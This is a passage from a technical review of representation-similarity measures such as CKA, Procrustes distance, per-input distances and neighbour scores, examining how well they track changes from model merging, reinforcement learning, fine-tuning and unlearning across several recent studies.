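Nguyen and colleagues tested RegMean on eight copies of ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP's image model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. CKA between the merged model and the parents declined with depth, which is consistent with small errors in early layers growing in later ones. Their method, RegMean++, computes $X_i$ by passing the data through the layers already merged. This raised CKA in the middle and deep layers and increased average accuracy from 82.4% to 84.4%. The parents averaged 90.3%. Two other versions of the model showed similar CKA trends, with accuracy gains of 1.2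 and 0.6 points.

Here a merged model that was more similar to its parents also performed better. But the two methods compared are closely related, and some of the rise in CKA follows from how they work. Both are designed to reproduce the parents' activations, and the matrices $G_i$ give more weight to high-variance directions, as linear CKA does. A merging method that protected an important low-variance direction might improve accuracy without raising CKA much.

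The accuracy gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 90.4% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, but only from 70.0% to 70.5% on a dataset of car models. Comparing the changes in CKA for these two classifiers would be more informative than the average trend, because CKA should have risen much more for the traffic sign classifier if it tracks what the merge preserved.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) used CKA on models whose weight changes they had deliberately split. Their paper, *Model soups need only one ingredient*, proposes MonoSoup, which tries to obtain the benefits of merging from a single fine-tuned model. For each layer, they wrote the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights as a sum of separate directions,

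$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

ordered by strength $\sigma_i$. MonoSoup divides this sum into a few strong directions and a remainder of weak ones, then gives each part its own weight. The dividing point depends on how evenly the strengths are spread.

Adding only one part of the split to the pretrained weights produces a "strong-only" or "weak-only" model. The code described in MonoSoup's *CKA Deep Dive* (2026) averages each image's activations over its tokens, then computes linear CKA block by block between the pretrained model and each of the fine-tuned, MonoSoup, strong-only and weak-only versions. *CKA Deep Dive* advises users to interpret the scores together with accuracy.

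Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concluded from their CKA results that the weak part preserved pretrained features on unfamiliar kinds of images and specialised the model only mildly on ImageNet, its training data. The weak part still mattered for accuracy. When the team removed the weakest directions from the update of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, accuracy fell substantially on both ImageNet and shifted versions of it, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the sum of the squared strengths. On 20 smaller image tasks, by contrast, a handful of directions was enough.

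This is close to an example of a change that looks mild by CKA but matters for behaviour, but the CKA test adds the weak part to the pretrained model, while the accuracy test removes it from the fine-tuned one. Comparing the fine-tuned and strong-only models directly, with both CKA and accuracy, would show whether it is such an example. Weak directions in the weights also need not be low-variance directions in the activations. For an input $x$, direction $i$ contributes $\sigma_i u_i(v_i^\top x)$ to the layer's output, so a direction with a small $\sigma_i$ can have a large effect if inputs vary a lot along $v_i$.

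### When more specialisation stops helping

Merging is useful only if the parents have learned different things, so the most similar parents can't be the best ones. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal (2024) studied this trade-off in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*. They fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in two copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers), one on mathematical word problems and the other on code. They then combined the copies and tested them on problems that require both mathematics and code.

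Their method wasn't weight averaging. At each layer $l$, the combined model ran both feed-forward blocks, $E_A$ and $E_B$, and mixed their outputs in a fixed proportion:

$$x^{(l)}=\alpha E_A^{(l)}(x^{(l-1)})+(1-\alpha)E_B^{(l)}(x^{(l-1)}).$$

As fine-tuning continued, both copies kept improving at their own tasks and CKA between them fell. The combined model's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, so plotting it against CKA gave a U-shaped curve. Pari and colleagues found this shape whether they measured CKA on the combined task or on text like GPT-2's original training data. They conclude that specialisation helps up to a critical point, after which the two representations become too incompatible to combine.

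A U shape makes CKA hard to use as a guide, because a fall in CKA accompanies better merging on one side of the minimum and worse merging on the other. To find out which side a pair of models is on, researchers have to test the merged model at several stages of training, which already gives them the loss they would use CKA to predict.

It is also unclear whether falling similarity caused the later deterioration. CKA fell steadily during training, so plotting any other steadily changing quantity in its place, such as the number of steps, would also give a U-shaped curve. Pari and colleagues tried to keep the models compatible by adding original training data to the fine-tuning. In a version where a small trained router sets the mixture of models for each token, the loss was 1.35 with the extra data and 1.30 without it. If the extra data did keep CKA higher, this result counts against their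 explanation. Otherwise, it shows only that the remedy didn't work.

### Does similarity predict which merges fail?

The best evidence that representations predict merging success uses a plain distance instead of CKA. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned several language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, then merged the eight versions of each model using five methods. Some tasks kept most of their accuracy after merging, while others lost much of it. With plain averaging of Qwen2.5-3B models, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.7% on SST-2 (film review sentiment) and from 73.2% to 38.0% on WNLI (identifying what pronouns refer to). Differences between tasks were statistically highly significant, but differences between merging methods were not.

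They then merged all 28 possible pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B models and tested what predicted the loss in accuracy. Their measure was the average Euclidean distance between the parents' last-layer activations on 40 inputs drawn equally from the eight tasks. They compared it with four measures of conflict between the parents' weight changes, such as the cosine between task vectors. They report p-values but not the sizes of the correlations, which can be calculated if the tests were the usual two-sided ones on 28 pairs.

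| Merging method | Activation distance: p-value | Implied correlation | Best weight measure: p-value | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.098 | 0.32 |
| SLERP | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.186 | 0.26 |
| TIES | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.170 | 0.27 |
| DARE | 0.145 | 0.28 | 0.635 | 0.09 |

Activation distance did better with every method. Its correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation, though Cao and colleagues call them strong. With 28 pairs, the gap between 0.59 and 0.32 could be due to chance.

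The pairs aren't independent either, because they come from only eight models. WNLI is in seven of the pairs. It has the lowest similarity to the other tasks and the worst losses in the eight-way merge, so this one task could produce much of the correlation. It is also an odd task to rely on, because its public validation set has only 71 examples and accuracy on it fell to 12.7% in the eight-way merge of Qwen2.5-14B models. The task has two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the relevant information would score about 50%. A score this far below that suggests that the merged model systematically reversed the labels or gave answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

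An intervention by Cao and colleagues gives somewhat better support. They took a group of eight models in which one task had lost 70.8% of its performance after merging, and replaced that task with others whose activations were closer to the rest of the group. The worst losses in the two new groups were 17.8% and 19.1%. Since they removed a task already known to fail, a random replacement would probably have helped too. Comparing close replacements with random ones would show how much the distance measure adds.

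Their theoretical argument explains why distance should matter. If two parents' activations are a distance $\Delta$ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least $\Delta/2$ from those of one parent, so the larger of the two squared distances is at least $\Delta^2/4$. This bound follows from simple geometry, but the full theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the parents' weights has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the collapses the theorem is meant to explain. Being far from a parent's activations also doesn't necessarily make the merged model's answers wrong, since a classifier may still separate the classes.

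Cao and colleagues didn't test CKA, so their result doesn't show that it would have failed. There is still reason to expect distance to do better, because averaging combines weights in fixed coordinates. A rotation of one parent's activations relative to the other's can therefore ruin a merge, and it changes the distance but not CKA.

Measures based on weights may still be useful when the parents learned the same task. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues examined all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. They report that merging improved accuracy when the two weight updates pointed in similar directions, and often reduced it when they didn't. Part of this result is built into the merging method they used, Model Stock, which multiplies the average update by

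$$\lambda=\frac{2\cos\alpha}{1+\cos\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two updates. At a cosine of 0.9 the merged model keeps 95% of the average update, but at 0.2 it keeps only a third and so falls back towards the pretrained model. A second test avoids this problem. They chose which models to average by the cosine between updates alone, and the result performed about as well as when they chose by validation accuracy.

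These findings need not conflict, because one study merges models trained on different tasks and the other merges models trained on the same task. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) similarly found, in a larger comparison of 190 task pairs, that no metric correlated strongly with merging success for all methods. A metric that predicts success well for one method may therefore predict it poorly for another.

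The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. *RECALL* (2025) used an RBF kernel to measure the similarity between adjacent layers of a single language model, and found that it dropped noticeably among both the early and the late layers. The paper reasonably concludes that merging should not treat all layers alike, but differences between layers within one model don't show which two models will merge well.

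### What a score can't show when the true change is unknown

In all these studies, researchers know how a merged model performs, but they don't independently know what changed inside it. Sigrist and Waldis (2025) used probes to recover more linguistic information from merged Qwen2.5 models than from either parent, yet the merged models' task scores mostly lay between the parents' scores. The merge may have combined information from both parents without the later layers using it, or it may only have made existing information easier for a simple probe to read. Lower similarity to the parents would be consistent with either explanation, and also with a loss of information.

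A worked example shows how little a score against a parent can reveal. Suppose fine-tuning gives each of two parents some new features, in directions that the original model didn't use. The new features are unrelated to each other and to everything else, and each parent's additions contribute a part to the Gram matrix that is a tenth the size of the original. Four possible merged models would then have these scores:

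| What the merged model contains besides the original features | CKA with first parent | CKA with second parent |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents' additions in full | 0.9951 | 0.9951 |
| Both parents' additions at half strength | 0.9969 | 0.9969 |
| Neither parent's additions | 0.9950 | 0.9950 |
| Only the second parent's additions | 0.9901 | 1.0000 |

A merge that keeps everything both parents learned scores almost the same against the first parent as a merge that loses all of it. The successful merge includes the second parent's features, which the first parent lacks, and this lowers the score nearly as much as losing the first parent's own features would. The half-strength merge, which plain averaging would produce if activations depended linearly on the weights, scores highest. Comparing the merged model with both parents reveals a merge that favours one of them, as in the last row.

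Most of each score comes from features that all the models share, so a high score between a merged model and its parent may mainly reflect what both inherited from the original model. Subtracting the original model's activations before computing CKA removes this shared part, as *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) does when comparing fine-tuned models with one another.

A more decisive experiment would use a change that the researchers made themselves. They could merge an edited copy with the original at several strengths, then do the same with a control copy whose weights changed by the same amount but only to reinforce existing answers. If CKA fell equally in both series, it would be measuring the size of the weight change rather than its effect on the model's answers.

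## Fine-tuned and unlearned models compared with their originals

A fine-tuned or unlearned model comes from a single original, so its similarity score against that original is easier to interpret than a merged model's score against one of its several originals. Researchers usually also know which behaviour the training targeted and can measure it directly. In some recent studies, the behaviour changed a great deal while CKA stayed close to 1. In others, CKA fell clearly, but the size of the fall poorly predicted how much the targeted behaviour had changed.

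### Reinforcement learning at a CKA above 0.999

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied two stages of training that developers often add after a language model's initial training. Mid-training continues ordinary training on a smaller set of better data, here about 27 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code and science. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards the model for answering problems correctly. They measured CKA for three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1 are ordinary Transformers, while Nemotron-H replaces most attention layers with a different mechanism, Mamba.

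The pass rates and response lengths in the table are for 200 held-out mathematics problems from MATH500. The CKA values are the lowest the paper gives for any layer and type of text.

| | Granite-3.3 | LLaMA-3.1 | Nemotron-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, original model | 16.9% | 2.6% | 66.6% |
| Pass rate after mid-training | 75.5% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Pass rate after RL | 79.5% | 64.6% | 83.0% |
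| Median response in tokens: original, mid-trained, RL | 120, 2,254, 1,700 | 158, 1,052, 1,188 | 452, 1,928, 1,780 |
| Lowest CKA, original and mid-trained | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Lowest CKA, mid-trained and RL | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9993 |

CKA clearly detected the changes from mid-training. Granite's CKA dropped most in the last layer, to about 0.63 on maths questions and 0.89 on Wikipedia articles and web pages. Runwal and colleagues link the larger drop on maths to the model's new tendency to write out long solutions. The other two models don't follow the same pattern. Nemotron-H's CKA on maths questions fell to 0.41 at layer 48 of 52 and recovered to 0.75 by the last layer. LLaMA's CKA fell further on web pages (to 0.71) than on maths questions (to 0.78), although its pass rate on maths rose by 40 points.

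RL then raised the pass rates of LLaMA and Nemotron-H by more than 21 points each, with CKA at 0.9993 or higher in every layer. In Nemotron-H, mid-training had lowered CKA to 0.41 and accuracy by five points. The low CKA reflected a real change, since mid-training also made the model's responses four times as long. But someone using CKA to find which stage had improved this model's maths would have picked mid-training instead of RL.

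Mid-training changed Granite's weights by 17.5% of their norm and RL changed them by only 0.03%, so the much larger fall in CKA after mid-training is unsurprising. But the size of the weight change is a poor indicator of RL's effect. Applying RL to the original Granite without mid-training moved the weights by 0.04%, yet scores on AIME, a harder maths competition, stayed near zero. CKA between the original Granite and this RL-only model would be a useful control. If it were also above 0.999, CKA could not distinguish a successful round of RL from an unsuccessful one.

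The tiny drops in CKA after RL are measurable. When Runwal and colleagues recomputed the scores on random halves of their 200 inputs, the standard deviation was at most 0.0001. By the cosine formula, a score of 0.9993 means that the Gram matrix gained a new part 3.7% the size of the old one. Reporting the CKA as 1.00 would hide this small change.

Their measurements may also have missed RL's largest effects. They gave the models fixed texts and averaged the activations over each text's tokens before computing CKA. They did not compare activations while the models were generating solutions, which is what RL trains them to do. Averaging also dilutes a change at the few tokens where a model selects its next step.

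Long solutions can turn a tiny internal change into a large change in accuracy. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake at one token in 2,000, and RL reduces that to one in 5,000. Over a solution of 1,700 tokens, the chance of making no mistake rises from 43% to 71%. A high CKA score would still be correct, because the model would be nearly the same at every step.

### Refusals that appear at a CKA of 0.95

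Unlearning is meant to change how a model responds to particular inputs, so CKA measured on those inputs is more likely to detect the change. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested this on three vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In one experiment, they trained the models on 1,500 harmful text prompts to make harmful answers less likely and one fixed refusal more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary prompts the same. They then tested whether the models would also refuse harmful requests presented as images.

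In LLaVA, the model with the simplest connection between its image and language parts, unlearning reduced the success rate of harmful visual prompts from 86% to 1%. CKA between the original and unlearned models on harmful visual inputs was 0.95, which Balaji and colleagues describe as almost no change. They call the result a boundary effect, meaning that the boundary between answering and refusing moved at the output while the internal representations stayed almost the same.

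Each of the three models was unlearned once from text and once from images. In five of these six cases, as expected, a lower CKA on the untrained type of input went with stronger transfer of the unlearning to that input. This is some evidence that CKA tracks the effect of unlearning, but six cases from three differently built models can't establish much.

The boundary explanation for LLaVA is doubtful. A score of 0.95 means that the Gram matrix gained a new part a third the size of the old one, so the change was not that small. The real change could also be much larger than the score suggests, because Balaji and colleagues computed CKA separately for harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images. They had trained the model to give the same refusal to all harmful prompts, so unlearning probably pushed the activations for those prompts in a common direction, and centering would remove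 that shift.

Linear CKA can miss a large change when it is computed only on the prompts that unlearning targets. Suppose a layer has a participation ratio of 25, and unlearning adds the same vector to its activations for every harmful prompt. The vector is as long as a typical centered activation vector and points in a direction the layer did not use before. CKA between the original and unlearned layers is exactly 1 on the harmful prompts alone, because centering removes the shared shift. On an equal mix of harmful and safe prompts, it is about 0.62 if the original layer didn't already separate the two groups.

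The training method also rules out a pure boundary effect at the last layer. Training left the original weights frozen and changed only small additions (LoRA adapters), which for this experiment were in the language model's attention layers. The matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for each possible next word therefore stayed the same, so the model's output can change only if those activations change. The change in activations may be small or lie in a direction with little variance.

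Balaji and colleagues write that they used debiased CKA, but the formula in their paper is the standard one. If they used the standard version, their score could overstate how similar the models are, because they had only 100 inputs of each kind.

A further test suggests the refusals were shallow. The team showed the text-unlearned models 90 new images with harmful requests written in various styles. The table gives two estimates of how often the models complied.

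| | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognised refusal phrase | 69% | 58% | 64% |
| Answer judged unsafe by a classifier | 16% | 19% | 39% |

The true rates probably lie between the two rows, because the first counts garbled replies as successes and the second misses many unsafe answers. Three people checked a sample of outputs and found that the classifier had missed 74% of the unsafe answers from unlearned models.

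InstructBLIP's CKA fell earliest and furthest, starting around layer 20, but the model was no more resistant than LLaVA as measured by the classifier, so a larger change in representation did not mean more thorough unlearning here.

### Early layers look alike even without unlearning

Balaji and colleagues found that CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped sharply only in the final ones. The training had also changed the weights most in the last eight layers. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found a similar pattern in image models. CKA changed mostly in the later representations, with a sharp late drop in ViT and a more gradual one in Swin-T. The difference may arise because ViT relates every part of an image to every other part, while Swin-T works on small windows and combines them in stages.

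Their main experiments removed the influence of 3,000 training images. They scored each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without those images. For each of three sets (the forgotten images, the remaining training images and new test images), they subtracted the gap in accuracy from 1, then multiplied the three results, so a perfect match scores 1.

One of the strongest methods, NegGrad+, increases the error on the forgotten images while training on the rest. It raised the score from 0.62 to 0.93 on ViT-Small and from 0.67 to 0.98 on Swin-Tiny. Unlearning worked on both architectures despite their different CKA profiles, so it doesn't seem to require a sudden drop in CKA in the last layers.

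The choice of layer matters a good deal. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven methods to unlearn one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18, and compared the results with networks retrained from scratch without that class. In the first three of the four layers they examined, even the original network, before any unlearning, had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Most of the unlearned networks scored about the same. Only two methods stood out, and both badly damaged the network.

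This is plausible because early layers mostly detect simple visual patterns, which a network learns with or without pictures of aeroplanes. But if the model already scores 0.9 before unlearning, a score of 0.9 afterwards doesn't show whether the method worked.

### Differences that accuracy misses

The methods were much easier to tell apart at the last representation before the classifier. The next table compares networks at that layer, with each CKA value averaged over ten retrained networks. Yong and colleagues trained the linear probes with the original labels, including the forgotten class. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the networks on five images from that class and counted the epochs (passes over the images) until accuracy on the class reached 90%.

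| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | CKA on forgotten class | CKA on other classes | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% | 15–16 |
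| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% | – |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% | not reached |

All five unlearning methods in the table look nearly perfect when judged only by accuracy on the forgotten class, but CKA shows that none of them reproduces the effect of retraining. Pairs of retrained networks scored 0.777 to 0.836 on that class, and every unlearned network scored well below that range. Detecting this difference depended on using inputs from the forgotten class, since the original network's score on the other nine classes was already within the range for retrained networks.

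However, a low CKA is not enough to support the title's claim that the knowledge is "not gone". A network can differ from the retrained ones because it still contains the old information or because unlearning damaged it in a new way. The probes are better at separating these cases, and they often disagree with CKA. POUR-P had one of the highest CKA scores but retained the most recoverable information. SCRUB was further from the retrained networks by CKA than the original was, but its probe accuracy was almost the same as theirs. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between closeness to the retrained networks by CKA and by probe accuracy is about −0.3. This is too few methods to be evidence of a real negative relationship, but the two measures clearly do not agree here.

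Relearning results are also inconclusive. POUR-D had the highest CKA with the retrained networks but recovered the class faster than SSD did. Amnesiac had a very low CKA and never recovered the class. SCRUB recovered it fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes dropped to zero as it did, so the speed may reflect a fragile network more than hidden knowledge. Only two of three POUR-D runs and seven of ten retrained networks recovered the class at all.

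Yong and colleagues also prove that two networks can give identical outputs while their representations differ. In their construction, one network's activations for the forgotten class are shifted by a fixed vector that doesn't affect the classifier's output. CKA computed on the forgotten class alone would not detect this shift. The team measured average shifts separately and found a difference that CKA had missed. On the other nine classes, SSD's CKA with the retrained networks was 0.897, not far below the average of 0.926 among the retrained networks themselves. But SSD's average shift from the original network pointed partly away from the shift that retraining produced, with a cosine of −0.34, compared with 0.54 for a retrained network.

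### Gradual change under editing, abrupt change under unlearning

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed facts in language models using AlphaEdit, an editing method, and ReLearn, an unlearning method. They varied the number of training samples from 1 to 10,000. Their unlearning also taught the model a new answer to replace the old one, so the two methods had much the same goal. The table compares the CKA scores for both methods with a plain distance measure (L2).

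| Training samples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, editing | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| CKA, unlearning | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.692 |
| L2 distance, editing | 0.054 | 0.368 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| L2 distance, unlearning | 0.013 | 0.286 | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.948 |

CKA declined gradually and then levelled off under editing, but fell abruptly between 10 and 100 samples under unlearning. Luo and colleagues call this a phase transition, which is a strong term for a pattern in five measurements at sample sizes a factor of ten apart.

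To produce these numbers, the team took the logarithm of each model's raw CKA scores and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores that all lay between 0.998 and 1 could produce the same table. The table therefore shows the shape of the change but not its size, and a value of 0.566 can't be compared with the 0.63 for Granite.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, CKA between the unlearned models and their originals rose from 0.576 to 0.692, so the models appeared to become more like their originals. But the L2 distance kept growing over the same range, so at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to the total amount of change.

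The method that lowered CKA more did not have the larger effect on answers. Accuracy on questions about the targeted subject reached at most 50–60% with editing and 30% with unlearning. Unlearning was better at preserving answers about other subjects.

Luo and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They found that editing mostly rotated the main directions of the models' weight matrices and rescaled them slightly, while unlearning shrank some directions much more. Linear CKA ignores rotations of a layer's activations, which may explain part of the contrast. It is hard to say how much, because a rotation inside one weight matrix does not usually rotate the whole layer's activations.

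### Two readings of a high score

When behaviour changes but CKA stays high, the measure may have missed an internal change, such as a shift shared by all inputs, a rotation or a change in a low-variance direction. Alternatively, the representation may have stayed the same while later layers changed how they use it.

Whether the representation changed matters most for unlearning. If it didn't, the information the developer wanted to remove is probably still there, and another kind of prompt or a little fine-tuning may bring it back. For RL, an unchanged representation might be good news, since it would mean the model had learned to make better use of what it already represented.

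Swapping parts between the two models could separate these readings. Pick a layer and split each model there into a lower part $h$, which produces the activations, and an upper part $g$, which turns them into an output. The original computes $g_0(h_0(x))$ and the changed model computes $g_1(h_1(x))$. Because the two models' neurons correspond, one can also run the two hybrids:

$$g_0(h_1(x))\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_1(h_0(x)).$$

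If the first hybrid shows the new behaviour, the activations at that layer carry the change, and a CKA near 1 there means CKA failed to detect it. If only the second hybrid shows it, the change is in the later layers and the high score was accurate. Sometimes both hybrids will show part of the new behaviour, or neither will, because the training changed both halves together. Repeating the swap at several depths would then help locate the change. Gain and colleagues did something similar when they gave a merged translation model the final layers of one parent.

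For LLaVA, the output matrix is the same in both models, so at the last layer the first hybrid is the unlearned model, which refuses. The high score can therefore accurately indicate an unchanged representation only in earlier layers, and the experiment would show how early.

A follow-up experiment could show why CKA missed a change. One could add only the average difference between the two models' activations on harmful prompts to the original model's activations. If the original then starts refusing, the change is a shift shared across prompts, which centering removed. If it doesn't, one could transplant the rest of the difference in pieces, separating high-variance directions from low-variance ones.

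For RL-trained models, the comparison should use the models' own solutions as well as prompts. Researchers could give both models the same half-finished solution and compare the activations at its last token, since the next step depends on those activations. A matched control would help too, such as the RL run without mid-training, which moved the weights just as far but achieved little.

Probes and relearning tests can show whether the old information survived, but they can't locate the change on their own. Their results need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the forgotten data, where one is available. In the experiment by Yong and colleagues, a probe recognised the forgotten class 45% of the time in a network that had never trained on it, so a score well above chance didn't prove that unlearning had failed. Large language models are rarely affordable to retrain, and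 researchers have started to look for changes in their individual features. They use sparse autoencoders (networks that represent activations with a few active features) on fine-tuned models and a measure of missing features on unlearned ones.

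## Measures that compare positions and neighbourhoods

When linear CKA stays high after an edit, the activations can be compared more directly. Procrustes distance and per-input distances measure how far the activations have moved, while neighbour-based scores measure how well each input keeps its nearest neighbours. Both kinds of measure can detect changes that CKA misses, but researchers have mostly tested them on synthetic data or separately trained networks, not on small edits.

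### Procrustes distance

For centered $X$ and $Y$ with the same number of neurons, the squared Procrustes distance is

$$d^2=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

Here $Q$ is any rotation or reflection, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Ding and colleagues first scale both representations to Frobenius norm 1, so $d^2=2(1-s)$, where $s=\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$ is a similarity between 0 and 1.

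Take the layer with variances 100, 10 and 1 again, and delete the last two components. Up to a common factor, $X^\top Y$ has one non-zero singular value, 100, and the two norms are $\sqrt{111}$ and $\sqrt{100}$. So

$$s=\frac{100}{\sqrt{111}\times\sqrt{100}}\approx 0.949,$$

against 0.995 for CKA. The gap arises because variances enter $s$ unsquared. It widens when an edit removes many small components. In the earlier example with one component of variance 100 and a thousand of 0.316, deleting the thousand gives $s\approx 0.49$, while CKA is still 0.995.

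Procrustes doesn't have this advantage when an edit affects only a few inputs. If 1% of a large input set receives the activations of random, unrelated inputs, the Procrustes similarity $s$ is about 0.99 and CKA is about 0.98, so $s$ is less sensitive here. Reporting the Procrustes distance (0.14) instead of $s$ makes the same change look larger, as does reporting the angle instead of CKA.

Like CKA, Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections. For an edited copy, one can also compute the plain distance $\lVert X-Y\rVert_F$. The squared plain distance minus the squared Procrustes distance is the part of the change that a rotation or reflection could undo. When an edit swaps inputs c and d in the four-input toy layer, the squared plain distance is 8 and the squared Procrustes distance is 0, so the entire change is a reflection.

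Procrustes distance takes modestly more computation than linear CKA. Both need the matrix $X^\top Y$, but Procrustes adds a singular value decomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. In the deletion tests by Ding and colleagues, Procrustes distance crossed the detection threshold earlier than CKA did, though CKA later ranked higher on language models in the ReSi benchmark.

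### Distances for each input

An edited copy shares its coordinates with the original, so there is no need to align anything. For input $i$, with activations $x_i$ before the edit and $y_i$ after it, the two usual measures are

$$d_i=\lVert y_i-x_i\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i=\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^\top(y_i-\bar y)}{\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert\,\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all inputs. The Euclidean distance $d_i$ ignores nothing. The centered cosine $c_i$ ignores a shift shared by all inputs and any change in the length of the centered vector. Without centering, the large offset that language models' activations usually share would push every cosine towards 1.

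Both measures need one pass over the activations and give one number per input, so averaging need not hide a change to ten prompts out of 10,000. Sorting the inputs by $d_i$ puts those ten at the top if they moved further than the rest. In the toy swap, the cosines are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which identifies c and d as the changed inputs, while linear CKA is exactly 1 and so does not detect the change.

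Unlearning may have shifted the representations of all the harmful prompts in the same way in the LLaVA experiment. Euclidean distance would also detect such a shift, but centered cosine and CKA miss it when computed on those prompts alone.

A large $d_i$, like a low CKA, needs to be compared with the values that harmless edits produce. In the example above, deleting only the component with variance 1 moves the activations by 9.5% of their typical length, and random noise can move them as far.

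### When cosine and CKA disagree

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to the language models GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Some copies were fine-tuned on clean data, and others on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples had wrong answers, typing errors or grammatical errors. The paper compares a clean-trained and a noise-trained copy of the same pretrained model, layer by layer.

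Flipping 40% of the sentiment labels in the training data reduced Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing or grammatical errors at the same rate left it above 94%. In the final layer, linear CKA between the models trained on clean and flipped labels was 0.612 on test inputs whose predictions stayed the same and 0.260 on those whose predictions changed. In a separate check, models trained on clean data with different random seeds had a linear CKA of at least 0.890 with each other.

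CKA was lower where behaviour changed, but it was also well below 1 where behaviour didn't. This pattern didn't hold for Llama-2 on question answering, where CKA was slightly higher on the inputs whose predictions changed. Three further Llama-2 runs on sentiment with 40% of the labels flipped ended at accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so a result from one run may not hold for another.

The paper argues that cosine and CKA are complementary. If noise only rotated the representation, cosine would fall but CKA would stay near 1. For example, if a rotation turns every centered vector by 60 degrees, each cosine is 0.5 and CKA is 1. A low cosine with a high CKA therefore suggests that the change is close to a rotation.

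The measures can also disagree in the other direction, with cosine staying fairly high while CKA drops. Suppose an edit pushes a random half of the inputs one way along an unused direction and the other half the opposite way, each by half the length of a typical activation vector. The cosine between each input's activations before and after the edit is still about 0.89. But the pushes follow a common pattern, so they add up in the Gram matrix, and in a layer with a participation ratio of 25 CKA falls to about 0.62. This combination can therefore mean that the edit introduced a new distinction between groups of inputs.

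The paper goes too far in calling a low CKA "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how the inputs relate, because Davari and colleagues produced low scores by moving activations in ways that left a classifier's accuracy intact. In the paper's own experiments, cosine and CKA followed consistent patterns, so neither disagreement appeared. This may be because wrong labels did so much damage that any reasonable measure would have detected it.

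### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest neighbours score uses only the identity of each input's closest neighbours. Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in representation $X$. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

The score is unaffected by rotations, shifts, rescaling and any other change that preserves the neighbour lists. Finding the lists requires comparing every pair of inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs.

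A small example shows what happens when one input moves. Put six inputs on a line, at a = 0, b = 1, c = 3, d = 10, e = 11 and f = 13. An edit moves c to 14.5 and leaves the others in place. With $k=2$, the lists are:

| Input | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | b, d | 0.5 |
| b | a, c | a, d | 0.5 |
| c | b, a | f, e | 0 |
| d | e, f | e, f | 1 |
| e | d, f | d, f | 1 |
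| f | e, d | c, e | 0.5 |

The neighbour score, the average of the per-input shares, is 0.58. Only c moved, but a, b and f also lost a neighbour, so the shares identify the moved input less clearly than $d_i$ does. Linear CKA on the same positions is lower, at 0.48.

CKNNA combines the two approaches by restricting CKA to near neighbours. It keeps a pair $(i,j)$ in the numerator only if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ in both representations:

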